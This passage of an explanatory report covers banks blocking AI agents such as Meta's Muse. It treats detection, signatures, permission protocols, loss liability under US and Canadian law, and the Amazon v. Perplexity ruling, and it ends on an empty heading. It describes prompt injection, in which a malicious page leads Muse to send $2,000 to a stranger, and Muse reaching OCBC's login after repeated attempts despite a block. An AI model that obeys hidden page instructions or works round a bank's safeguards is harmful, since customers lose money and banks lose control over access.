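A fairly accurate test can still stop far more people than agents. Suppose a bank has a million logins a day, 1,000 of them from agents, and its test catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags only 1% of the people. The bank would stop 950 agents and 9,990 people, or more than ten people for every agent. Schwab reported only dozens of attempts a week by a particular agent, so the ratio of people to agents stopped there could be much higher.

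A bank can instead look at what the user is trying to do. Adding a recipient and immediately sending it $5,000 is risky whether the customer, an agent or a thief does it. The bank can hold that payment for review without determining who made it, though this will sometimes delay a legitimate payment, such as one to a new roofer.

### Extra login checks

When a login looks suspicious, the bank can ask for more evidence. One option is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle with distorted letters or pictures that is meant to show that a human is present. It does little to show who that person is, and picture puzzles exclude blind customers unless the bank offers another version.

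A one-time code doesn't stop an agent if the customer passes the code on, and it shuts out people who have lost their phone or are traveling without a signal. An elderly man whose daughter helps him with his bills may fail the check because she has the computer and he has the phone.

Asking the customer to confirm each payment in the bank's own app gives better evidence of what she wants, but it takes more effort than entering a login code. An inaccessible app would also create the same problem for disabled customers as an inaccessible puzzle.

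### What a cryptographic signature proves

An agent can identify itself to websites by signing its requests under a protocol called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key on a website it controls. The agent uses the private key to sign each request and includes a pointer to the public key. The bank fetches the public key once and uses it to check the signatures. An impostor that copies the agent's name fails this check because it doesn't have the private key.

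*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular web address signed the request. If that address belongs to Meta and Meta has kept the key safe, the bank can be confident that the request came from Meta's agent. According to the draft, the signature doesn't show whether the agent is benign or the request is authorized. It also doesn't authenticate the human user.

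Muse could therefore correctly sign a transfer that a malicious web page had tricked it into making. The draft requires the signature to cover the bank's web address but not the contents of the form, which include the amount and the recipient. An agent can sign the contents too, but the bank would still know only what Muse had sent, not whether the customer had approved it.

Signing is also voluntary. The protocol is for honest companies that want websites to recognize their agents, and a thief has no reason to sign. If banks used signatures mainly to refuse agents, honest companies would have a reason not to sign.

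### Signing schemes in use, and Muse's first signatures

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted Web Bot Auth as a working group draft on 1 September 2026. Companies were already using it. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's browser service for agents sign their requests. Google signs only some of its requests, calls its version experimental, and still advises websites to check network addresses first. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which are for card purchases, also build on Web Bot Auth.

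Muse was late to identify itself as an agent. In late September, Tom Loosemore, who runs a website that looks up British bin collection dates, had a friend in the United States send Muse to find one. In *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, Loosemore (2026) writes that Muse used the ordinary web page, although the site also had routes meant for software, and didn't declare itself an agent. He contrasts this with a principle large banks had just published, that everyone involved in a transaction should know when an agent is helping and whom it is acting for.

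This partly changed within weeks. Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed that Meta had been signing some of Muse's requests since around 12 October, and that the number was growing. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, found no mention of the signatures in Meta's public documentation for its crawlers. Segura saw only a relatively small number of signed requests and said websites still needed fingerprinting to catch the rest. Muse therefore had only partial support for Web Bot Auth by the end of October, and a bank couldn't assume that an unsigned request came from a person.

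### Adding the customer's permission

Other proposals are meant to give websites information about the person behind an agent. One is the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, which Meta is developing with Sierra, a maker of customer service agents. The two companies announced it on 6 October. When Hong asked whether Muse could still help with money if more banks blocked agents, Meta declined to comment and pointed to Poppy.

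Under Poppy, a company publishes a file that lists what agents may do on its site. The customer signs in on the company's page and chooses whether the agent can view her account, make changes, or both, according to the Personal Agent Protocol website. If a bank adopted this, a customer who only wanted Muse to check her balance could tell the bank directly, and the bank could refuse a transfer. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), published by the independent tracker at poppy.md, says that Visa's scheme proves which agent is calling, while Poppy covers whether the customer has given the agent access and what it may do.

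Permission to make changes still isn't approval of a particular payment. According to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, Poppy 1.0 came out in November and Muse now looks for a Poppy file first on every site it visits, but signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still only planned. The summary also found that the financial technology company Mercury had a Poppy file, but in an older version that doesn't work with 1.0.

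Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has proposed a way for its customers to block one abusive user of a shared agent without blocking everyone else. They can identify that user by a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one person, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. This could help a bank that let Muse in and then had trouble with one account. Cloudflare argues that blocking all shared agents will stop working once most web traffic comes from agents, but it gave no figure for their current share.

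### The Straits Times test of OCBC's block

In the December test in Singapore, OCBC's site blocked Muse at first, but Muse reached the login page after repeated attempts. Koh and Chee don't report that it got any further. The test is the clearest public evidence of how one of these blocks performs.

Hadar Michaelis, OCBC's head of group technology information security, said the bank had safeguards to detect AI agents and prevent them from accessing its internet and mobile banking or acting there on their own. He said OCBC would "continue to review and enhance these safeguards where appropriate". It isn't clear whether he was responding to the test result or describing the bank's general policy.

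The first refusal shows that OCBC had a working technical block, not just a rule. The later attempt shows that the block was incomplete, but OCBC may have had further safeguards behind the login page, so the test doesn't show whether Muse can enter OCBC accounts. One trial also can't show how often the block fails, why it let Muse through, or how it would respond to another agent.

### A ban in the terms and a technical block

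A contractual ban is a rule the customer accepts. It applies even when the bank fails to notice the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent by itself. If a customer breaches the terms by giving Muse her password, Muse may still be able to log in. A technical block stops the connection or the action whatever the contract says, but only when the bank recognizes the agent.

Mills reports that most banks' guidelines require people to log in themselves. But guidelines written for people can be unclear about agents. Tan Su Shan, chief executive of the Singapore bank DBS, said every bank now has to check whether its terms treat a customer's agent as the customer or as a third party. If the agent counts as the customer, using it may not break a rule against sharing a password with others.

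Public statements such as "We do not permit agents" often leave unclear whether the bank has a contract clause, a technical filter or both. For most of the technical blocks below, the evidence comes from the bank itself or unnamed sources. Only OCBC's block has a published test by an outside party.

| Bank | Rule or warning to customers | Technical block |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Warns against sharing passwords | Yes, for agents it detects |
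| Bank of America | No specific term reported | Limits reported, method not disclosed |
| Charles Schwab | No specific term reported | Yes, it blocks login attempts |
| Citi | Does not allow agent logins | Not described |
| Morgan Stanley | No specific term reported | Yes, according to unnamed sources |
| Wells Fargo | New terms | Not confirmed |
| RBC | Bans agents from pages behind the login | Announced, method not disclosed |
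| BMO | Does not permit agents | Announced, method not disclosed |
| CIBC | No specific term reported | Announced, method not disclosed |
| TD | Warns against sharing passwords | Announced, method not disclosed |
| Scotiabank | No specific term reported | Unspecified limits |
| National Bank | No known policy | No known policy |
| OCBC | Warns against sharing passwords | Yes, but incomplete in the December test |
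| DBS | Warns against sharing passwords | Would not say |
| UOB | Warns against sharing passwords | None reported |
| Standard Chartered | No specific term reported | Yes, for agents from outside its network |

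## Who bears the loss when an agent moves money wrongly

Some banks allow agents, and a block like OCBC's can fail, so an agent may send a customer's money to the wrong place. In the United States, a customer who had given the agent her password would usually bear the loss. The main law is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and limits consumers' losses from unauthorized transfers from their accounts. It protects consumers well against theft, but much less when they chose to give someone access to the account.

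### What makes a transfer unauthorized

Under federal regulations published online in the eCFR, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer starts it "without actual authority" and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If Muse moved $500 from a customer's checking account to her own savings against her wishes, she would have trouble showing that the transfer was unauthorized, because she would still have the money.

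The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished the access device". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees Regulation E, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that a consumer can use to start transfers. A bank password fits this description, and Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) explicitly includes usernames and passwords.

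Suppose a woman gives her brother her debit card and PIN so that he can withdraw $40, and he takes $400. Under the Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* (2010), a consumer who gives someone access to her account is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave. The CFPB kept this rule when it took over the regulation.

A customer who lent her brother her bank card can end her liability for his future transfers by telling the bank that he is no longer authorized to make them. Anything he takes after that is unauthorized, even if he still has the card. Someone who stops using Muse should therefore tell her bank that Muse is no longer authorized and change her password, because disconnecting Muse in Meta's app doesn't notify the bank.

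Regulation E covers consumer accounts, not business accounts, and generally excludes wire transfers. A baker who uses Muse for Small Business would have to rely on her bank agreement and state commercial law.

### The $50 and $500 limits

The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets the customer's share of the loss by how quickly she reports the problem. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her password, she owes at most $50. If she takes longer, she can owe up to $500, but any amount above $50 can only be for transfers after those two days that the bank can show an earlier report would have prevented.

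If she learns of the theft on Monday but doesn't report it, and the thief takes $2,000 on Friday, she can owe $500, and the bank has to return the other $1,500. If the thief had taken the $2,000 before Monday, she would still owe only $50, even though she reported it late.

A customer can lose more than $500 if she ignores her statements. Once the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorized transfer, she has 60 days to report it. If she misses that deadline, she can be liable for the full amount of any later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

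The bank can't charge a customer even $50 for an unauthorized transfer unless it has first told her about her liability, whom to contact and which days count as business days, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains. It also can't charge her more for being careless, though whether she gave someone access does matter. A customer who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps the same protection against a thief as one who memorizes it.

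### A $2,000 transfer the customer approved

Suppose a customer has given Muse the password to her checking account, and $2,000 goes from the account to a stranger. Who bears the loss depends on how the transfer happened.

If Muse showed a customer the amount and the recipient and she approved them, she bears the loss. Regulation E does not entitle her to a refund just because she regrets the payment. The same is true if a criminal deceived her with a forged invoice, since she still authorized the transfer. This gap in the law is older than AI agents and also affects people who send money to scammers through payment apps.

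This outcome is settled and doesn't depend on what Muse is. She either made the payment using Muse as a tool or, if Muse is more like a human assistant, gave it authority to pay.

### Muse misreads the request

Now suppose she asked Muse to send $200 to her sister, and it sent $2,000 to someone with a similar name. If the law treats Muse like the brother with the debit card, she is liable for the whole $2,000. In October, before most of the banks' new terms, *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026), a financial technology newsletter article, described this effect of sharing a password.

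Under Regulation E, a "person" is a human being or an organization such as a corporation. Muse is neither, so the customer could argue that the exclusion for people she gave access to doesn't cover software.

That argument could backfire, because a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer started it. If Muse isn't a person and nobody else was involved, the natural conclusion is that the customer started the transfer herself with a faulty tool, which would still leave her out $2,000.

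She might argue instead that Meta started the transfer, because Muse runs on Meta's computers and a corporation does count as a person. The bank would reply that she gave Meta her password by typing it into a virtual machine that Meta controls. The planned Confidential VM could help her argue that Meta never had her password, but it would also make Muse look more like her own tool.

She therefore probably loses on any of these readings, though no US court appears to have ruled on such a case.

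### A malicious page misleads Muse

Suppose instead that a stranger hid instructions in a web page, and Muse followed them and sent him $2,000. Liability is least settled in this case, and the customer could bear almost none of the loss or all of it.

Her best argument is that the stranger started the transfer. He is a person, she never gave him her password, and he had no authority to move her money. The transfer would then be like one made by malicious software that had taken over her browser while she was logged in to her bank.

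The official commentary helps her somewhat, because it treats a transfer as unauthorized when the person who made it got the access device through fraud or robbery. The CFPB applied similar reasoning to callers who trick people into revealing their logins. OBA (2022), a bankers' association, called the bureau's December 2021 answers on liability "not favorable for banks". But those answers interpret existing law and don't mention AI agents. The stranger in this example also never obtained the password.

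The bank would argue that Muse started the transfer with a password the customer had supplied. If she gave her brother her debit card and a con man persuaded him to make a payment with it, she would probably bear the loss. The bank would say she should bear the loss from Muse's transfer for the same reason, because she gave Muse the means to make it.

She would owe at most $50 if a court accepted her argument and she had reported the transfer promptly, but $2,000 if it accepted the bank's. The comparison with a hijacked browser seems closer, because Muse has no judgment of its own that the law could hold it responsible for. But the bank would stress that she chose to let Muse act in her account even though strangers can mislead it.

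The bank could also struggle to prove its case. In a lawsuit over a disputed transfer, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires the bank to prove that the consumer authorized it. The bank has a record of the login, but the malicious page and the customer's original request would be in Muse's records. Better records could protect both the customer and the bank. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a November conference discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software.

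### A thief steals the password

If a thief gets a customer's password through a fake bank website and sends himself $2,000, the transfer is clearly unauthorized. The customer owes at most $50 if she reports it in time. This is true even if she also gave the password to Muse, as long as the thief didn't get it through Muse.

The outcome is less certain if a thief steals the customer's password from Meta, for example by escaping from one virtual machine into another. She gave access to Meta but not to the thief, who took the password without permission from either of them. On an ordinary reading of Regulation E, she should keep her protection, but her bank might argue that she accepted this risk when she shared the password.

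Citi appears to have put that argument into its terms. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi changed its online terms in the week before 21 November. Under the new terms, a customer who gives an outside agent access is responsible for everything it does, even if someone hacks it. The article also lists JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens among banks that had revised their terms.

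### Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect three days after that article. In its summary of them, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank tells customers that requests through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The terms apply to customers who keep using online banking after 24 November, even if they don't sign anything.

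According to the summary, a customer who uses an outside agent authorizes Wells Fargo to share the information the agent needs, and the agent company's privacy terms then govern that information. She is also responsible for managing the agent's access. Wells Fargo reserves the right to restrict or block some agents, but the summary includes no general ban.

The agreement's own wording is firmer than "may be treated", which leaves the bank a choice in each case. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new Section 15, which decides the matter in advance: an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The section also includes a warning in capital letters that customers use agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK".

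Wells Fargo's May agreement already made customers responsible for transactions by their representatives, including ones the customers "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. But the agreement defined a representative as a person, so the rule may not have covered Muse. Under Section 15, the agent's instruction counts as the customer's own, whether or not the agent is a representative.

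Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that several large US banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Under Wells Fargo's updated terms, a customer who lets another person into her account is responsible for what that person does there, including through the bank's own AI tools.

### How far a contract can reduce federal rights

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act prohibits a bank's terms from waiving a customer's rights under the act. The official commentary also bars agreements that make a customer liable for more of an unauthorized transfer than Regulation E allows. If a thief steals a customer's password from her laptop, Section 15 can't raise her share of the loss from $50 to $2,000.

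Section 15 may be evidence that the customer knew the risk, but it probably can't make a stranger's theft a transfer she authorized. Under the regulation, the test is whether the person who started the transfer had actual authority, and that should depend on what the customer permitted. Wells Fargo could reply that Section 15 doesn't raise any limit, because it makes the transfer authorized. But by that reasoning, a bank could also declare every transfer made with a stolen password authorized, and the federal limits would have no effect.

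| How the $2,000 left the account | Customer's likely loss under Regulation E | What the banks' new terms could change |
|---|---|---|
| She approved the transfer | $2,000 | Nothing |
| Muse misread her request | $2,000, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting Muse's transfers | Little, though they weaken the argument that Muse isn't a "person" |
| A malicious page misled Muse | Unsettled, either $2,000 or at most $50 with prompt notice | They give the bank another argument, which may conflict with the ban on waivers |
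| A thief stole the password from her | At most $50 with prompt notice | Nothing |
| A thief stole the password from Meta | Probably at most $50 with prompt notice | Citi's terms reportedly put the loss on her, but may be unenforceable |

The new terms therefore change less than the headlines suggest. Regulation E already leaves the customer with the loss when an agent misreads her request, and the terms can't remove her protection against ordinary theft. They matter most for business accounts, which Regulation E doesn't cover, and for consumers in cases where the law is unsettled.

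Terms saying that customers use Muse at their own risk could discourage valid claims. A customer who reads them may not dispute a transfer that the bank would have to refund. Wells Fargo's May agreement also sends most disputes to private arbitration and waives class actions. Such clauses can delay clear rules, because arbitrators' decisions don't bind later courts. Lawyers still expect lawsuits over agents, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

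Banks had noticed the uncertainty well before Muse. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, held a symposium on payments by AI agents in the fall of 2025. The resulting paper, *Agentic AI Payments*, has a chapter on what existing law covers and where it has gaps.

### What US regulators said in October and November

No federal regulator appears to have said publicly during those two months who pays when a customer's agent makes a mistake. Officials' comments on the banks' October restrictions were private.

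The most relevant public document came from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework covers AI that banks use in their own business, such as for lending or detecting fraud, but not an agent that a customer brings in from outside.

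The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge an agent by the harm it could do, not by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This approach would also be useful for customers' agents. By the same reasoning, Muse with a read-only Plaid connection is a smaller risk than a much cruder agent with a bank password.

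The OCC's supervisory framework doesn't set expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Judging by the titles in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), it is the only bulletin on AI that the OCC issued between the October blocks and 2 December.

Federal banking agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance all year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to address them, as Pape (2026) reported in September in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The OCC's April guidance on the models banks use, for example, doesn't apply to agents.

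The banks' new terms may have changed regulators' priorities. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) relayed a report that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for what agents do. This suggests that regulators consider the question open, though an examination is not a finding that the terms are unlawful.

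### Getting the money back from Meta or Link

A customer who can't recover the $2,000 from her bank might turn to Meta. Meta isn't known to have promised to repay users for mistaken bank transfers, so she would probably need to show that it broke its contract with her or was negligent.

Even if she won, Meta's terms could limit what she recovered. Its general terms for Facebook and its other products have long capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous year. It is unclear whether the same cap governs Muse. If it does, someone on the free plan who lost $2,000 could get back at most $100, although some state laws restrict such caps.

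Regulation E might also apply to Meta directly. As OBA explains, the regulation can cover a payment app that doesn't hold the customer's account, if the app issues its own login for making transfers and has no agreement with the bank. A customer could argue that her Muse login is this kind of login. Meta could answer that Muse uses the bank's own password, and that the company never offered a bank transfer service. The customer's argument is untested, but if it succeeded, Meta would have to investigate and correct unauthorized transfers, and the customer wouldn't have to rely only on a contract or negligence claim.

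Link's purchase protections don't cover a mistaken bank transfer, but paying through Link can still leave the customer better off, because she keeps the rights that come with her payment method. If she used a credit card, a separate federal law caps her liability for unauthorized use at $50. But that cap also depends on whether the person using the card had authority, so it wouldn't necessarily apply to a purchase that Muse misunderstood.

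### Canada

Canada has no direct equivalent of Regulation E for transfers made through online banking. Who bears the loss depends mainly on the customer's agreement with her bank, which typically requires her to keep her password secret. If she gives it to Muse, the bank can argue that she broke the agreement before any money moved, without having to establish whether Muse is a "person" or who started the transfer.

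If a thief stole a client's password through a fake website, the client would have a good claim under RBC's guarantee to reimburse fraud victims. If Muse misread her request and sent $2,000 to the wrong person, she would have trouble showing fraud. If a malicious page misled Muse, there would be fraud, but RBC could point out that the criminal tricked her agent and that she had shared her password.

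An American bank can't make a customer bear more of the loss from an unauthorized transfer because she was careless with her password, but a Canadian bank may be able to refuse a refund for that reason.

Federal rules protect Canadians more firmly when they pay by credit card. The Bank Act generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized transactions to $50, unless she was grossly negligent. For debit cards, banks follow a voluntary code that protects customers from losses beyond their control, but it deals mainly with cards and PINs, not with software that logs in to online banking. Canada's proposed open banking rules wouldn't cover these losses either, because they leave out payments.

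A customer who disagrees with her bank can make a formal complaint. The bank has 56 days to deal with it, after which she can go to the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments, an independent body that reviews such disputes for free. The ombudsman can recommend compensation but has had no power to force a bank to pay it.

If Muse sends $2,000 of a customer's money to a stranger, deposit insurance won't cover the loss. The Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation repays insured deposits when a member bank fails, and here the bank is still solvent and has carried out an instruction to pay.

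## Which routes remain open, and who should decide

Despite the bans, an agent can still work with a customer's money in several ways. Banks still send account data to apps, card networks let approved agents pay, and a few financial companies have built accounts or connections for software. On most of these routes, the company that holds the money limits what the agent can do, so safety depends less on Muse asking permission and the customer reading the prompt.

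### A data feed, with consent in the chat

The read-only feed through Plaid survived the October restrictions. Citi, for example, kept it when it refused agent logins.

A customer can now agree to share her bank data during a conversation with an AI agent. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a loan applicant whose credit score alone is too low. Previously, she would have waited for a loan officer to check her income and spending by hand. Now Sierra's agent asks to connect her bank account through Plaid Link, Plaid's consent screen. If she agrees, the agent reviews her cash flow and continues the application in the same chat.

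The agent gets only data and no means of payment, despite the headline. The feed can't empty her account, but it can harm her in ways that a spending limit wouldn't prevent. The lender might see purchases she would rather keep private, or the agent might misread an irregular income. She can end the connection in Plaid Portal, and her bank can also cut it off. Either step stops new data but doesn't by itself erase what the lender already has.

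### Card payments by approved agents

Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card transactions, according to American Banker. The customer enrolls a card, the agent pays with a token that stands in for the card number, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the charge.

The agent can buy things but can't open the bank account. It can spend up to the card's credit limit, or up to the balance if the card draws on a checking account, unless the customer or her wallet sets a lower limit. Link's one-time card for Muse is much more restrictive because it covers a single purchase at a price the customer has approved.

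The customer can withdraw access by removing the card from the agent's wallet or asking her bank to block it. Her bank can also refuse the agent's payments without asking her, as JPMorgan reportedly does.

### A separate account with a spending limit

Robinhood, an American brokerage app, launched agentic trading and a credit card for agents in May. Its agentic accounts keep the agent's money separate from the customer's other funds. Customers can set hard spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap.

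A customer with $20,000 at Robinhood might put $500 in the agent's account. If the agent trades badly, or a malicious web page causes it to buy a worthless stock, she can lose the $500. The agent can't lose the other $19,500, even if nobody notices the attack, provided that it can't borrow or move more money into its account.

The off button protects her less because it can stop new orders but can't reverse earlier ones. Robinhood's terms also leave her with "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", so she bears any loss herself, though the small account keeps it small.

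She would have trouble setting up the same thing at an ordinary bank. A second checking account usually uses the same password as the first, so an agent that logs in to spend $500 can also reach her savings. An account at a different bank would keep the money separate, but the agent could use it only if that bank let agents log in.

Meena Athinathan, the consultant who spoke at American Banker's conference in Orlando, praised Robinhood's design. But she thought regulators still needed to agree on who should be responsible for an agent's errors or for fraud committed through one, which no company could settle alone.

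### Direct connections built by the bank

Morgan Stanley, whose block on third-party agents became public in October, is also opening two of its systems to outside agents, according to a CNBC report relayed by Private Banker International. Companies use the two systems, ShareWorks and Equity Edge, to run their employees' stock plans.

A client company's agent connects through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to data sources, and pulls data and insights directly, without a web page or a person logging in. Mark Mitchell, a product chief at the bank, expects that corporate clients eventually "will not be logging into ShareWorks or Equity Edge." A small group had early access, and the bank planned to extend it to all 3,400 of the service's clients by next year.

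The two policies are compatible because Morgan Stanley blocks agents that log in with a customer's password but admits those that connect through its own channel, where it knows which company sent them. Mitchell describes read-only access, so the main risk is a leak of employees' stock records. Morgan Stanley isn't known to have published a cap on losses or a procedure for withdrawing access, although it runs the connection and can close it.

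Direct connections can also carry payments. Chris Ward of Truist told the Orlando audience that corporate treasury systems already let software move money this way, with limited and logged authority. He expects consumers' agents to need the same kind of permissions, with limits the bank sets. He said banks won't "just let the agents rip". Athinathan wanted banks to send all agents through one controlled "choke point" until regulators write rules. Schwab's trial connection for traders is an early consumer version, and it doesn't let the model move clients' funds.

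| Route | What the agent can do | What caps the loss | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed through Plaid | Read the accounts the customer chose | It can't move money; no cap on harm from misused data | Customer disconnects it, or the bank cuts it off |
| Card for an approved agent | Buy from merchants | The card's limit, or one approved purchase with Link | Customer removes the card, or the bank declines charges |
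| Robinhood's agentic accounts | Trade or spend within a separate account | The money in that account and the customer's limits | One-tap off button |
| Morgan Stanley's stock plan connection | Read plan data for a corporate client | None published, as far as is known | No published procedure, as far as is known |

None of these would let Muse pay a bill from an ordinary checking account at a bank that has banned it. Meta would need an agreement with the bank for that.

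### Is Meta negotiating with the banks?

It is not confirmed whether Meta is designing an approved route with any of the banks that blocked agents. Neither Meta nor any of those banks is known to have announced talks, and no established news outlet is known to have named a bank taking part.

Meta and the banks have each described something they could negotiate about, but their public statements fall well short of showing that they are negotiating. When a reporter asked Meta about the blocks, the company pointed to Poppy, its permission protocol, which would let a bank allow an agent to read balances but not make transfers. RBC's Bruce Ross set out conditions for letting agents in, and JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon objected to "just any" outside agent, which leaves room for selected ones.

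Meta was less accommodating with Amazon. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta declined Amazon's request to remove its store from Muse. But banks can offer Meta more than a refusal, because Muse already depends on them for account data and card payments.

### Section 1033 and the right to one's own data

If negotiation fails, a customer might hope the law would force her bank to deal with her agent. The relevant US law is section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which entitles consumers to electronic copies of their own financial data.

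The CFPB finalized a data-access rule in October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other companies, would have to give consumers and the third parties they authorize 24 months of transactions, the account's terms and basic account information. The largest institutions were due to comply in April 2026.

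Banks never had to comply with the CFPB's data-sharing rule. According to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*, a federal court in Kentucky stayed the compliance dates on 29 October 2025 in a case brought by Forcht Bank. The court also barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsiders it. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) says the rule "exists on paper, but not in practice".

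The bureau is now writing a replacement. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported on 6 August that the bureau had sent its proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations, generally one of the last steps before the public can comment. The text was not yet public. No replacement is known to have taken effect, so the data feeds that Muse and ChatGPT use still depend on agreements between banks and aggregators, not on an enforceable federal rule.

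Two of the bureau's questions matter a great deal for agents. One is who can serve as a consumer's "representative" when requesting data, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees*. Dodd-Frank counts an agent or representative acting for an individual as a consumer, but Congress wrote that in 2010 and presumably had people and companies in mind. Meta could argue that it represents the customer and that Muse is only its tool, but that argument fails if the bureau limits representatives to people such as lawyers and trustees.

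The bureau also asked whether banks may charge for the data. A fee for each request would add little to the cost of a mortgage application, but it would be expensive for a company whose free AI agent checks millions of balances every morning.

Even the 2024 rule would not have given an agent the right to pay anyone. It covered the account details needed to set up a payment, such as account and routing numbers, but it didn't require banks to let outside software use their bill-payment pages.

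### Canada's consumer-driven banking law

Canada's equivalent is further behind and was not yet running when RBC and the other banks announced their bans. Parliament passed a first Consumer-Driven Banking Act in 2024, covering the basic framework, and the government set out the rest in its 2025 budget.

Under the plan, a customer would have the right to direct her bank to send her data to an accredited company. Muse could use the system only if Meta, or an aggregator working for it, had that accreditation.

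The first stage of the law covers only reading data. In the 2025 budget, the government aimed to add "write access", including payments, by mid-2027. Until that happens, a Canadian whose bank blocks Muse has no right under this law to have Muse pay her bills, and RBC's ban doesn't conflict with the law.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Without a data-access law that settles the matter, companies have turned to laws written for other purposes. The leading American case is about shopping, but its central problem also applies to the banks. The customer has given the agent permission to use the website, but the company that runs the site has not.

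Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant, which could shop in a customer's Amazon account at the customer's request. Amazon objected that the Assistant did so without identifying itself and against Amazon's terms. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

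Amazon had a strong precedent in its dispute with Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court ruled that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords, and that a company that continued after a cease-and-desist letter was breaking the law. On 9 March 2026, a district court applied similar reasoning and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts.

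The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 4 August. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that "whoever" means a person and that the Assistant is a tool, so either the customer or Perplexity had to be the one accessing Amazon (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

To decide which, the judges looked at how the data travels. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. When she asks for a product, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to go next. Her browser then contacts Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly, according to a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others, and the judges found this consistent with both companies' descriptions. They concluded that the customer was accessing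 Amazon with the Assistant's help.

McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the court also worried that ordinary customers could face criminal charges for shopping if using an agent against a website's wishes counted as hacking. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

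The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues in the district court because the judges had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two statutes.

### What Amazon could still do

Amazon did not have to let agents in, and ten days after that second defeat it began blocking Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If that accusation is about how Comet reaches Amazon, and Amazon can prove it, the factual basis for the August ruling could change.

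Constantin notes that both moves rest on contract law instead of hacking law. The appeals court had left this option open, saying in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Likewise, nothing in the ruling requires JPMorgan to accept a login from Muse or prevents the bank from enforcing its agreement with a customer who shares her password.

Barmann reported that banks were writing bans on agents into their terms, which makes sense after the Amazon ruling. But if the customer is the one accessing the website, a bank that wants to sue over an agent may have to sue its own customer. For this reason, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, asked where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users.

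### Why Muse might lose where Perplexity won

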